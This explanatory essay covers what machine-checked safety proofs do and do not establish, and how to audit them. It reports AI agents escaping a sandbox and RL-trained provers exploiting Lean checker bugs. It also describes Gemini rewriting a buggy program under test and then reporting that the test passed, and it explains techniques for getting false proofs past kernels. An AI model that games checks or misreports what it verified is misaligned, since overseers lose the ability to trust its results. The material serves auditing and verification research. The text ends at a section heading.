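# When machine-checked proofs about AI safety are true but say nothing about deployed systems

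## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof in which a computer program has verified every step. Mathematicians use such proofs when an argument is too long or intricate for human referees. Engineers use them to show that a program meets a written requirement on every possible input. The best-known proofs of this kind are for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a programme of "guaranteed safe AI", and in 2026 several papers presented machine-checked theorems about controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools.

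The statement that an AI system has a proof of safety combines several claims. A computer can settle the mathematical one by checking the proof. Proof checking cannot settle the others, which concern what the words in the theorem mean and what a particular machine does.

### The parts of a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. Widely used ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The user writes definitions that fix what the symbols stand for, uses those symbols to state a theorem exactly, and then writes a proof. A small component called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, describes it as a program with only the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them.

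The kernel checks types, much as a compiler does when it rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. People rarely write these expressions by hand for long arguments. Instead they use tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "do induction on this list", which generate the expression. Since the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness. Rocq also separates a small trusted core from the larger set of convenient tools around it, a division its developers call the de Bruijn criterion. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, even if an AI system found it by guesswork.

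When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms (statements accepted without proof). This holds even if the proof is inelegant or unintelligible. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, defended this point for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, an archive of 175,187 machine-written files. A critic had objected that one intermediate condition in the archive was the constant "true". Schiller answered that an unused step cannot invalidate a valid derivation, just as a proof remains valid if it establishes that 2 = 2 and never uses it. Schiller also distinguished whether a statement is derivable from whether the checking program is sound and whether the formal statement matches the claim people had in mind. Triviality does far more damage in a theorem's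 statement than in the steps of its proof, and safety theorems are vulnerable to trivial statements.

### A filter for an agent's actions

Suppose an AI agent proposes actions and its operators want to allow only those on an approved list. They can write the filter and a theorem about it in a few lines of Lean.

```lean
variable {Action : Type} [DecidableEq Action]

def gate (allowed proposed : List Action) : List Action :=
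  proposed.filter (fun a => decide (a ∈ allowed))

theorem gate_only_allowed (allowed proposed : List Action) :
    ∀ a, a ∈ gate allowed proposed → a ∈ allowed := by
  intro a h
  exact of_decide_eq_true (List.mem_filter.mp h).2
```

The first line introduces a type of actions and requires that a program can tell whether two of them are equal. The function `gate` takes two lists, the allowed actions and the proposed ones, and keeps each proposed action that is on the allowed list. The theorem is that every action `gate` returns is on the allowed list. The two lines after `by` are the proof. For example, if the allowed list holds `readFile` and `runTests`, and the agent proposes `readFile`, `deleteBackups` and `runTests`, then `gate` returns `readFile` and `runTests`.

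The theorem is true almost by definition. Lean's *Init.Data.List.Basic* documents `filter` as returning the elements of a list for which a test returns true. Lean's library already includes a theorem, `List.mem_filter`, which states that an element is in the filtered list exactly when it was in the original list and passed the test. Here the test is whether the element is on the allowed list, so the second half of that statement is the theorem. The proof still rules out some mistakes, since the kernel would have rejected it if the programmer had typed ∉ for ∈ in the definition of `gate`.

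The specification is the formal statement of what a system should do or never do. In the example, it requires everything leaving the gate to be on the allowed list. The model is the mathematical description that the theorem is about, in this case a function from two lists to a list. (From here on, "model" does not mean a trained AI.) The deployed system, by contrast, consists of processes on a server, with passwords, network connections and an agent sending requests.

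The theorem doesn't establish whether the list is a good one. It begins "for every list `allowed`", so it holds even for a list that includes `deleteBackups`, or one that includes every possible action. It also doesn't settle what counts as an action. If the engineers identify actions only by tool name, a single entry such as `runShellCommand` permits nearly anything a computer can do. And because the specification applies to each action separately, an agent may read a password file and then send an email, both with approval, even though nobody would have approved the two together.

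The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent's actions pass through `gate`. Suppose the engineers place the filter in front of the file tools and later give the agent a web browser that bypasses it. The agent's browser actions never appear in `proposed`, so the theorem remains true and the kernel would still accept its proof, even though the agent can now do things that nobody has listed. The claim that the deployed system does nothing the model rules out can be called the correspondence claim. It includes the claim that every action goes through the gate, and someone has to examine the deployed system to check it.

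Even inside Lean, the definition people reason about can differ from the code that runs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Linked Lists*, the library defines most list functions in the simplest way because that makes proofs easier. These simple versions use more stack memory as the list gets longer, so compiled programs automatically replace many of them with equivalent versions that don't. Lean's developers supply these equivalences, but nobody has supplied any for the browser.

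### Four conditions outside the proof

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give a general account of what lies between an accepted proof and a safe machine. They write Viol(P, x, s) for the relation that holds when program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification. Safety is then the statement

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\,\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

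or in words: on no input, after no number of steps, has P done the forbidden thing. The Π₁ of their title is the logicians' label for a claim of this shape, that every case passes a check which a computer can carry out. A Σ₁ claim is that at least one case passes, and a single example settles it. That a program has a flaw is a Σ₁ claim, and so is the claim that a given statement has a proof.

According to Kang and Kim, a proof of Safe(P) guarantees that a deployed system is safe only if the checker is sound, the theory is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the description of the system matches the deployed system. The proof does not establish any of these conditions.

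A sound checker accepts only correct proofs. But kernels, the code that checkers use to verify proofs, have had bugs, which is one reason independent checkers exist.

A theory, meaning a logic together with its axioms, is consistent if it does not prove both a statement and its opposite. Kang and Kim show why consistency is enough to make a proved safety statement true. If the theory proved Safe(P) but P were unsafe, some input would lead to a violation after a finite number of steps. Running P for that many steps is a finite calculation, which any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce, so the theory would also prove that the violation occurs, contradicting Safe(P). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so we always depend on some unproved statement. This dependence is mild, since every proof in the theory shares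 it and logicians have studied such statements for a century.

A definition of safety is adequate if it expresses what people mean by safety. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Kang and Kim count definitions among the things that different proofs can share. This fits mathematics better than AI safety. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, every theorem about the Riemann zeta function uses the same definition, and many people have had reason to read it. AI safety papers often introduce their own definitions of "governed" or "aligned", which perhaps nobody else has ever tried to use.

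The remaining condition concerns the schema, Kang and Kim's term for the rule that fixes which fact in the world each symbol of the model represents. For the filter, it would specify which requests on the server count as members of `proposed` and which events count as an action getting through. The schema cannot be wrong within the proof, because it is only a convention about what the symbols stand for, so people can judge it only by comparing the model with the machine. Kang and Kim's case is a sandbox, a closed test environment, from which AI agents escaped through a component that the sandbox's builders had treated only as a way to fetch software packages. A proof about the builders' description would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents.

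Pure mathematics has nothing that corresponds to this condition. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs only a sound checker, a consistent theory and a correct definition of the zeta function, because the function in the definition is the function the theorem is about. A safety theorem is always about a model of a separate, deployed system, which may change after the proof is finished. Kang and Kim add that mathematicians don't have to re-examine their three conditions for each new theorem, whereas an adversary can attack every deployed system by looking for places where it differs from the model.

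The more careful papers on AI separate what is proved from what is assumed about the system. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes "kernel-checked derivation" from "model-to-deployment transfer" and uses Lean only for the derivation. The transfer needs explicit assumptions about the system, and Lean does not check them. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) takes as given the physical signals its theorems refer to, and notes that kernel checking does not establish that an external observation is accurate.

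*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proves in Rocq that a certain kind of oversight holds for all programs, provided that the runtime, the software that executes those programs, faithfully implements the paper's model. The paper also offers evidence that the runtime does so. It compares the runtime with the model on more than 70,000 generated inputs and finds no disagreement, adds 36 tests matched to particular theorems, and runs some code obtained directly from the proved definitions. This is decent evidence, but the comparison covers a finite number of cases, all of them expressed in the model's terms. The model leaves out side channels, hardware faults and compromised environments, so tests on generated inputs would not be expected to reveal them.

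### What a proof adds to testing

Even if the link to the machine ultimately rests on tests, the proof is useful because it covers more cases than testing can. An agent with 40 possible actions has about 10¹⁶ possible proposals of exactly ten actions in a row, and testing them all at a million per second would take over three hundred years. Real inputs are longer and more varied. Kang and Kim cite Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence, and they give it a precise form. Under mild assumptions, any computable rule for when to stop testing, applied across all programs, passes infinitely many unsafe ones. Having a cleverer AI propose the tests finds more flaws within a given budget but does not change this result.

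This argument does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and checking every state, which is possible in principle, would count as a proof. In practice, a single gigabyte of memory has two to the power of eight billion possible states, too many for anyone to check.

A proof covers every case without running the program, usually by means of an invariant. This is a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation. For `gate`, which works through the proposals one at a time, the invariant is "everything kept so far is on the allowed list". It holds at the start because `gate` has kept nothing. Each step either drops an action or keeps one that it has just found on the list, so the invariant still holds. By induction, it holds for any number of proposals. The undecidability result rules out a single procedure that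 sorts every program into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove a particular program safe, though some safe programs have no proof in a given theory.

A proof adds little for a one-line filter, since a competent reader can see that it works. It adds more for programs too complex for any reader to hold in mind. A proof also helps after an accident. If a forbidden action occurs despite a gate with a checked proof, investigators have little reason to suspect the filter's logic and can start with the list and the paths that bypass the gate.

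An auditor of such a claim does best to start with the mathematics, checking whether the kernel accepted the proof and which axioms it used, since a machine can do most of that work. Next the auditor compares the theorem with what people claim it shows, then checks whether it has any content, because the remaining steps are pointless if it doesn't. The auditor then lists the proof's assumptions about the machine and examines the unverified code around the verified part. The last step is to compare the formal model with the deployed system, which usually takes the most work and determines how far the result can be relied on.

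## Confirming that the proof was checked, and from which axioms

People who announce a machine-checked proof usually publish a folder of Lean files and report that the files compile. An auditor can repeat the check instead of relying on the report. How strict the check should be depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its writer was aiming for a valid proof, even with mistakes, and malicious if the code was written to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category, so an unreviewed safety proof written by an AI system needs the strictest checks.

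### Building the files and listing the axioms

The auditor downloads the source files, deletes any compiled files that came with them, and runs Lean's build command, `lake build`. Lean stores compiled results to avoid repeating work, and an outdated or altered one could hide a proof that no longer checks. A clean build catches gaps in a proof and accidental bugs in tactics. It can take hours for a large project, but it is enough to reject many claimed proofs. Rute (2025), who works on AI and theorem proving, observed that many AI-written proofs don't compile. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a hostile project could take over the auditor's computer and alter Lean itself. The auditor should therefore build unfamiliar files on an isolated machine.

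The next step is to search for `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of an unfinished proof step. Lean accepts the step with a warning. A text search takes seconds, but it misses any `sorry` in a library outside the searched folder and raises false alarms over lemmas that the theorem never uses. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem whose own proof is finished, even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma that contains a `sorry`.

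The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, is more reliable. It lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems, and any `sorry` along the way shows up as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. Logicians understand all three well. Any other name on the list needs an explanation, as in this example:

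```lean
axiom log_bound : ∀ n : Nat, n < 100

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (log_bound 100) (Nat.lt_irrefl 100)

#print axioms anything
-- 'anything' depends on axioms: [log_bound]
```

The engineer wanted to assume that a certain log always has fewer than 100 entries, but wrote an axiom saying that every natural number is less than 100. This implies that 100 is less than itself, which contradicts a proof in Lean's library that no number is less than itself. The theorem uses the contradiction to derive any statement P, whether "the agent is safe" or its opposite. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because P follows from the axiom. Contradictory axioms also appear in published work on AI.

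The command is one line long and runs almost instantly. It doesn't show whether an axiom is true or consistent with the others. Rute doesn't rule out extra axioms, since one might stand for a known result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

### Comparing the statement and changing the kernel

A proof can pass all these checks without proving what it appears to prove. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file builds, the axiom list is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. In a safety proof, someone could redefine the symbol for "is on the allowed list" in the same way, many files away from the theorem.

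The remedy is to keep a copy of the statement that the prover cannot edit. Lean's tool for this is comparator. The auditor writes a challenge file containing the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and examines the data outside the sandbox, where the prover's code cannot run. It checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on match in the two files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

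The main drawback of Comparator is the human work it requires. Someone trustworthy has to write the challenge file or read all of it, and for a safety theorem that means reading the definitions of the system and of harm. Comparator is also slower than a plain build, and some services are designed for speed instead. To handle many proofs, Axiom Math's online proof checker, *verify_proof*, relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly, and its documentation recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

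Even a perfect comparison leaves the auditor relying on one kernel. An older tool, lean4checker, reads the compiled files and runs every proof through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem to Lean's records without having it checked. But it uses the official kernel, so it repeats that kernel's mistakes. Lean now comes with several independent kernels, which are separate programs for checking the same logic: nanoda, written in Rust; lean4lean, written in Lean and partly verified; and two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake comparator --paranoid` runs the comparison with several independently written kernels. The auditor then still depends on Lean's logic, on comparator and its sandbox, on the challenge file, and on there being no flaw that works against all the kernels at once.

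The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wants ordinary users to run independent checks routinely. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 also includes a build mode that skips the official kernel and leaves the checking to a separate command. A successful build alone would then not show that a proof had been checked, so an auditor should ask which commands the prover ran and on which version of Lean.

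### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof that runs to 13 million lines. In September 2026 the software security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows a bogus proof in a few lines of Lean with blue check marks beside them.

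Lean can settle some statements by calculation, for instance that a particular number is prime. Usually the kernel does the calculation by unfolding definitions, which is safe but slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but the answer is right only if the compiled code agrees with the definitions. For some library functions, programmers have written faster code by hand, and nobody has proved that it matches the definitions.

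The compiled code for `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a text, did not match its logical definition. Trail of Bits applied the function to the text "a truly marvelous proof" and asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives the empty string, because there is nothing at that position, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` added an axiom that the same piece was "a truly marvelous proof". Together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

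Running `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, alongside the three standard ones. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has created a separate axiom for each calculation of this kind, so an auditor can see where a proof relied on compiled code. Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel was not at fault, since it had correctly checked a deduction from a false axiom. A comparator run that permitted only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

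Other mismatches may remain. In the discussion of Rute's proposal in May 2025, Niels Voss estimated that Lean had hundreds of hand-written replacements and thought it very unlikely that all were correct. Still, a safety proof isn't automatically suspect because it uses compiled code. The tactic `bv_decide`, which settles questions about fixed-width computer arithmetic, relies on compiled code, and the Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy. However, they add the compiler to the trusted base, which is everything the proof doesn't cover that must be right for the guarantee to hold. An auditor who doesn't want to trust the compiler can ask for a proof without native evaluation.

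### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more serious because it does not show up in the axiom list. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system. The release of 22 July fixed it. A hostile program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, though cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

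On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Brossard (2026) reported in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean listed no axioms for the false proof. The kernel had dropped part of a type definition before checking it, and the proof hid an invalid expression in that part. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could also get false proofs past comparator.

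The same files passed nanoda, which did not have this bug. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug only about a week before, so the proof got past anyone using the older version. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI system had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Kiran Gopinathan traced the Lean bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after it was reported.

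OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used the company's internal AI systems to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. The fixes reached users in August with *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) gives an account of them:

- **Equality cache.** The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal can miss some equal pairs, so it might confirm A = B and B = C but not A = C. A store of earlier answers filled in A = C anyway, which made the result depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different false proofs.
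- **Data taken from proofs.** Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so it must stop people from extracting different data from them. In one situation the kernel skipped this safeguard.
- **Counter overflow.** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a false proof.

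Independent kernels would have helped, but no single alternative was enough in every case.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a type (Collatz) | Free of this bug, but an older version had another that the proof exploited | Had the same bug |
| Equality cache | Rejected both false proofs | No published result |
| Data taken from proofs | Accepted the false proof | Believed free of the bug |
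| Counter overflow | Free of the bug | Uses the same runtime |

*Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. With Selsam's three, that makes eight in releases between 22 July and 21 August. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Nobody had searched Coq's kernel with AI systems of this strength, so the difference doesn't show that Lean's kernel is worse. It does suggest that a low historical rate of discovery was weak evidence that few bugs remained. Selsam's bugs each needed a deliberately constructed input and would not arise from ordinary source code, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source.

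### Proofs written to be accepted

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that it doesn't matter if an AI system invents nonsense when writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject the invalid proof and force another attempt. He described the checker as a small, verified program and considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it, so the difficulty would move to the specification.

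Kleppmann's argument is right about ordinary errors, because a made-up lemma or a missing case is a random mistake and is very unlikely to coincide with a flaw in the kernel. But it overstates how secure the checker is. Kang and Kim point out that "the kernel accepts only correct proofs" is itself a claim about every possible input to a program, and that nobody has proved it for Lean's current official kernel.

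The objection to Kleppmann is that training can teach an AI system to exploit flaws in proof checking, even if it has no intention to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts, and developers reward the ones that the checker accepts. If one attempt happens to hit a flaw, the reward makes similar attempts more likely. Rute warned of this after a prover from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, learned to exploit a bug in Lean. Its false proofs used ordinary tactics, but the bug kept Lean from recording the theorem, so the kernel had nothing to reject. Even lean4checker wouldn't have been enough, since it doesn't check that the theorem is present.

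Stricter checks during training would help, but Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, replied to Rute that rechecking a whole project suits high-profile results and is too slow for a training loop. Developers therefore have a reason to use weaker checks during training, where finding flaws is rewarded most.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) sets out the terms of a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-written proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it need 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. A misleading theorem statement counts as a flaw, as does a bug in Lean. Max expects AI systems trained on Lean to cheat, because reinforcement learning has often produced cheating elsewhere.

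Thomas, who reviews code for the Mathlib project, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would notice. Comparator reduces a submission to inert data, which experts can inspect in many ways without running the attacker's code. For example, writing out the false Collatz proof's faulty definition as normal Lean source produces an error before the kernel checks it. Thomas worries more about a small trick inside a huge proof, since AI systems can generate a hundred million lines.

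Thomas's argument is persuasive for a result that experts care about, but most safety proofs won't get that much attention. For those, Kleppmann's conclusion holds only if the final check is stricter than the one the AI system trained against. An AI-written proof supported only by a successful build deserves real doubt for this reason alone. If comparator is run with several up-to-date kernels and allows only the standard axioms, a false proof can pass only if the same file exploits a flaw in every kernel. No source estimates that risk, but it is probably a small part of the total doubt about a deployed system. It is also the easiest part to reduce, because the auditor can keep the files and run them again whenever someone fixes a kernel.

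## Comparing the theorem with the claim made for it

Once several kernels have accepted a proof, the auditor knows that one particular statement follows from a short list of axioms. People who announce a proof rarely quote that statement and instead describe it in English, often using the word "verified". Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified. The remedy is to put the public sentence and the formal statement side by side and mark five things in each.

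The object is what the statement is about, down to the version. The property is what the object always does or never does. The range is the set of inputs for which the property holds. The conditions are whatever the theorem assumes, including its description of the machine. The fifth item is anything the proof doesn't cover that a reader of the public sentence would expect it to. The auditor can copy the first four from the files but has to work out the fifth.

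### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Anthropic's AI system Claude had "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries" (summary of *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). A library is code that other programs call, such as to read an image or unpack an archive. Proofs about compiled code used to take experts years, and those for the seL4 kernel alone took about twenty person-years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, used a headline in which Claude simply verifies the 123 libraries.

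The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. It can't call a library directly, so developers write small test programs, each of which takes a string of bytes and hands it to some of the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem kept the test programs and replaced the random inputs with a proof about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. In outline, each theorem has the form

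$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x| < 64\ \text{MB}\;\rightarrow\;\mathsf{NormalExit}(M,T,x)\bigr)$$

Here x is the input, T is one compiled test program, and M is a mathematical description of Linux running on a processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. NormalExit means that T finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error (a read or write outside the memory the program may use) or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers insert to stop the program if something they relied on turns out false.

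| | Public summary | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Compiled code of 123 libraries | 239 compiled test programs that call those libraries |
| Property | "Security properties" | Normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Range of inputs | Not given | Every input under 64 MB |
| Conditions | Not given | A model of Linux on RISC-V, and a single thread |
| Left unproved | Not given | Correct output, code the tests never reach, other processors |

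The range is the most impressive row. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer can only sample them, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Few files that these libraries process in practice are larger, apart from exceptions such as video and big archives.

The theorems cover less than the summary suggests. Each library has about two test programs but may offer hundreds of functions. Each theorem covers the calls that its test program makes, in the order and with the settings that the test's author chose. If a web server calls a function that no test uses, or calls a tested one from two threads at once, the theorem doesn't apply. Claude also found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched the code before proving anything about it. The proof then covers the patched version, and users of an earlier release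 still have the bug.

Two famous bugs from 2014 show where the property helps and where it doesn't. Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read memory past the end of a message. A theorem of this kind rules out such a bug, provided the test program reaches the faulty code. The same year, Apple fixed a duplicated line in its encryption code that made the software skip a signature check, which let attackers impersonate websites. Apple's faulty code would still have satisfied the property, because it never accessed the wrong memory or crashed.

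The processor matters because a compiler produces different machine code for each type. Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but each proof applies only to the RISC-V version. Most laptops and servers run x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, acknowledges that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V and presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program. Leip's announcement came eight days after Anthropic's, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

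The length of the proof doesn't belong in any of the five rows. Smith puts the project at 180 million lines and Keles puts it at a billion, but the difference doesn't affect what Claude proved. A short claim can still be specific, as EconoTimes showed by fitting both "no-crash" and "239 fuzz-test entry points" into a headline.

### Papers that state what Lean checked

Some authors do part of the comparison themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a legal problem about human oversight of AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but a client can't see whether a provider still has staff who can do so. The provider can vouch for its staff by promising to pay if the work turns out to be faulty, but to be credible, the promised payment may have to exceed the client's actual loss. Courts may then treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce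 it.

In Bauer's model, what courts enforce depends partly on what the market expects them to enforce. A function D takes the multiple of the loss that the market now expects courts to enforce and returns the multiple it will expect next. A fixed point is a multiple that D leaves unchanged. Markets that start above one particular fixed point move towards generous enforcement, and those that start below it fall to plain compensation, a multiple of 1.

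The paper's abstract describes its "order-theoretic core" as machine-checked, and the adjective is exact. Lean checks seventeen theorems, nine results and eight supporting lemmas, about functions that preserve order. The most striking is irreversibility: once expectations fall below the watershed, they stay there. Let u be the watershed, x a multiple at or below it, and Dₜ the function in force at time t, which may be lower than D because of some shock but is never higher. Then

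$$D_t(x)\;\le\;D(x)\;\le\;D(u)\;=\;u$$

The first step holds because Dₜ is never higher than D, the second because D preserves order, and the third because u is a fixed point. Repeating the argument shows that expectations stay at or below u at every later date. The argument involves no court, contract or AI system, so the theorem would hold equally well for fish stocks.

Bauer says that Lean did not check the condition for a watershed to exist, the tipping points, or the expected waiting times for a recovery. The numbers, including 1.77 for England's watershed, are calibrations. Bauer also assumes that courts will accept the preservation of human oversight as an interest worth protecting, but knows of no case in which one has. Irreversibility also depends on errors not becoming easier to prove in court. If they do, the new function is higher than D, the first inequality fails, and the theorem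 no longer applies.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists no axioms for any of the seventeen theorems. This output is accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it. The paper assumes its premises about courts outside the Lean file, so the command could not have listed them.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* uses the mark L4 for each statement that Lean has checked. Claims about deployment, such as whether an operating system's hooks catch every action, don't have this mark, so readers can see which kind of support each claim has.

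If a proof's authors haven't compared it with the claim made for it, someone else can. The Ethereum Foundation compared an announcement about SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, with the Lean files behind it. It used the version of the files uploaded on the day of the announcement and catalogued the assumptions and theorems in them, beginning with the axioms. The announcement had listed some assumptions that most such projects share, such as a sound Lean kernel and a faithful translation of the official RISC-V specification. It had also listed less common ones, including that memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism joining the proofs about separate components is correct. The last assumption is particularly important because the whole system could go wrong even if every component satisfied its own theorem.

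Often the most useful correction is to state what the theorem is about. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, wanted to show that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it is executed. Its engineers spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a proof in Rocq, which the company describes as a proof about the model. A separate proof later connected that model to the C++ function that decides whether to accept a transaction. Between the two proofs, the claim "we have proved that accepted transactions can pay their fees" would have been true of the definitions in the model but unproved for the software.

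### Correct proofs of a different statement

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs from the informal one it was meant to express. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a proof tool that produces a flawless formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Levine attributes the failure to how the task was defined, since the tool did what it was built to do.

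Something similar happened in late November 2025 with problem 124 on a well-known list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with several whole numbers d, called bases, that are each at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The powers of each base form a list, and the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that the answer is yes, and announcements credited it with settling a problem that had been open for nearly thirty years.

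In the statement that Aristotle proved, each list starts with the zeroth power, so every list contains 1, which makes the problem easy. Suppose the lists are merged in increasing order, and let x be any entry. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, which means that every whole number is the sum of some of the entries. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the merged list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.

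The conjecture that Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li published in 1996 starts the lists at a higher power and requires that the bases have no factor in common. Without the 1s, the argument fails. The smallest entry is then 3, the sums miss 1, 2 and 5, and the difficulty is to show that the gaps eventually stop. Aristotle's proof doesn't address this question. The easier wording comes from later papers by Erdős, so there was no mistake in Aristotle's proof or in Lean's check of it. The announcements presented a correct proof as a proof of the wrong conjecture, and noticing this required knowing the 1996 paper.

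Sometimes an AI system instead changes the object being checked. Formal methods researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked for a property-based test. Such a test generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the program without the bug, ran the test on the new version, and reported that it passed. The report was true, but it described the new version rather than the program the researchers had supplied. The same substitution can happen in a proof if the AI system writes both the proof and the formal version of the software. Comparator catches it only if the auditor's challenge file describes the real program.

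A faithful statement can also fall short of the claim made for it. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, is that for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressor's output gives back the original. This is weaker than "the compression is correct", which is how people might reasonably summarise it, because a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem and compress nothing. The theorem also applies only to files that the library's own compressor made, so it does not cover damaged files or files that an attacker wrote by hand, which are the ones a security engineer worries about most.

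### Vericoding and the weight on the specification

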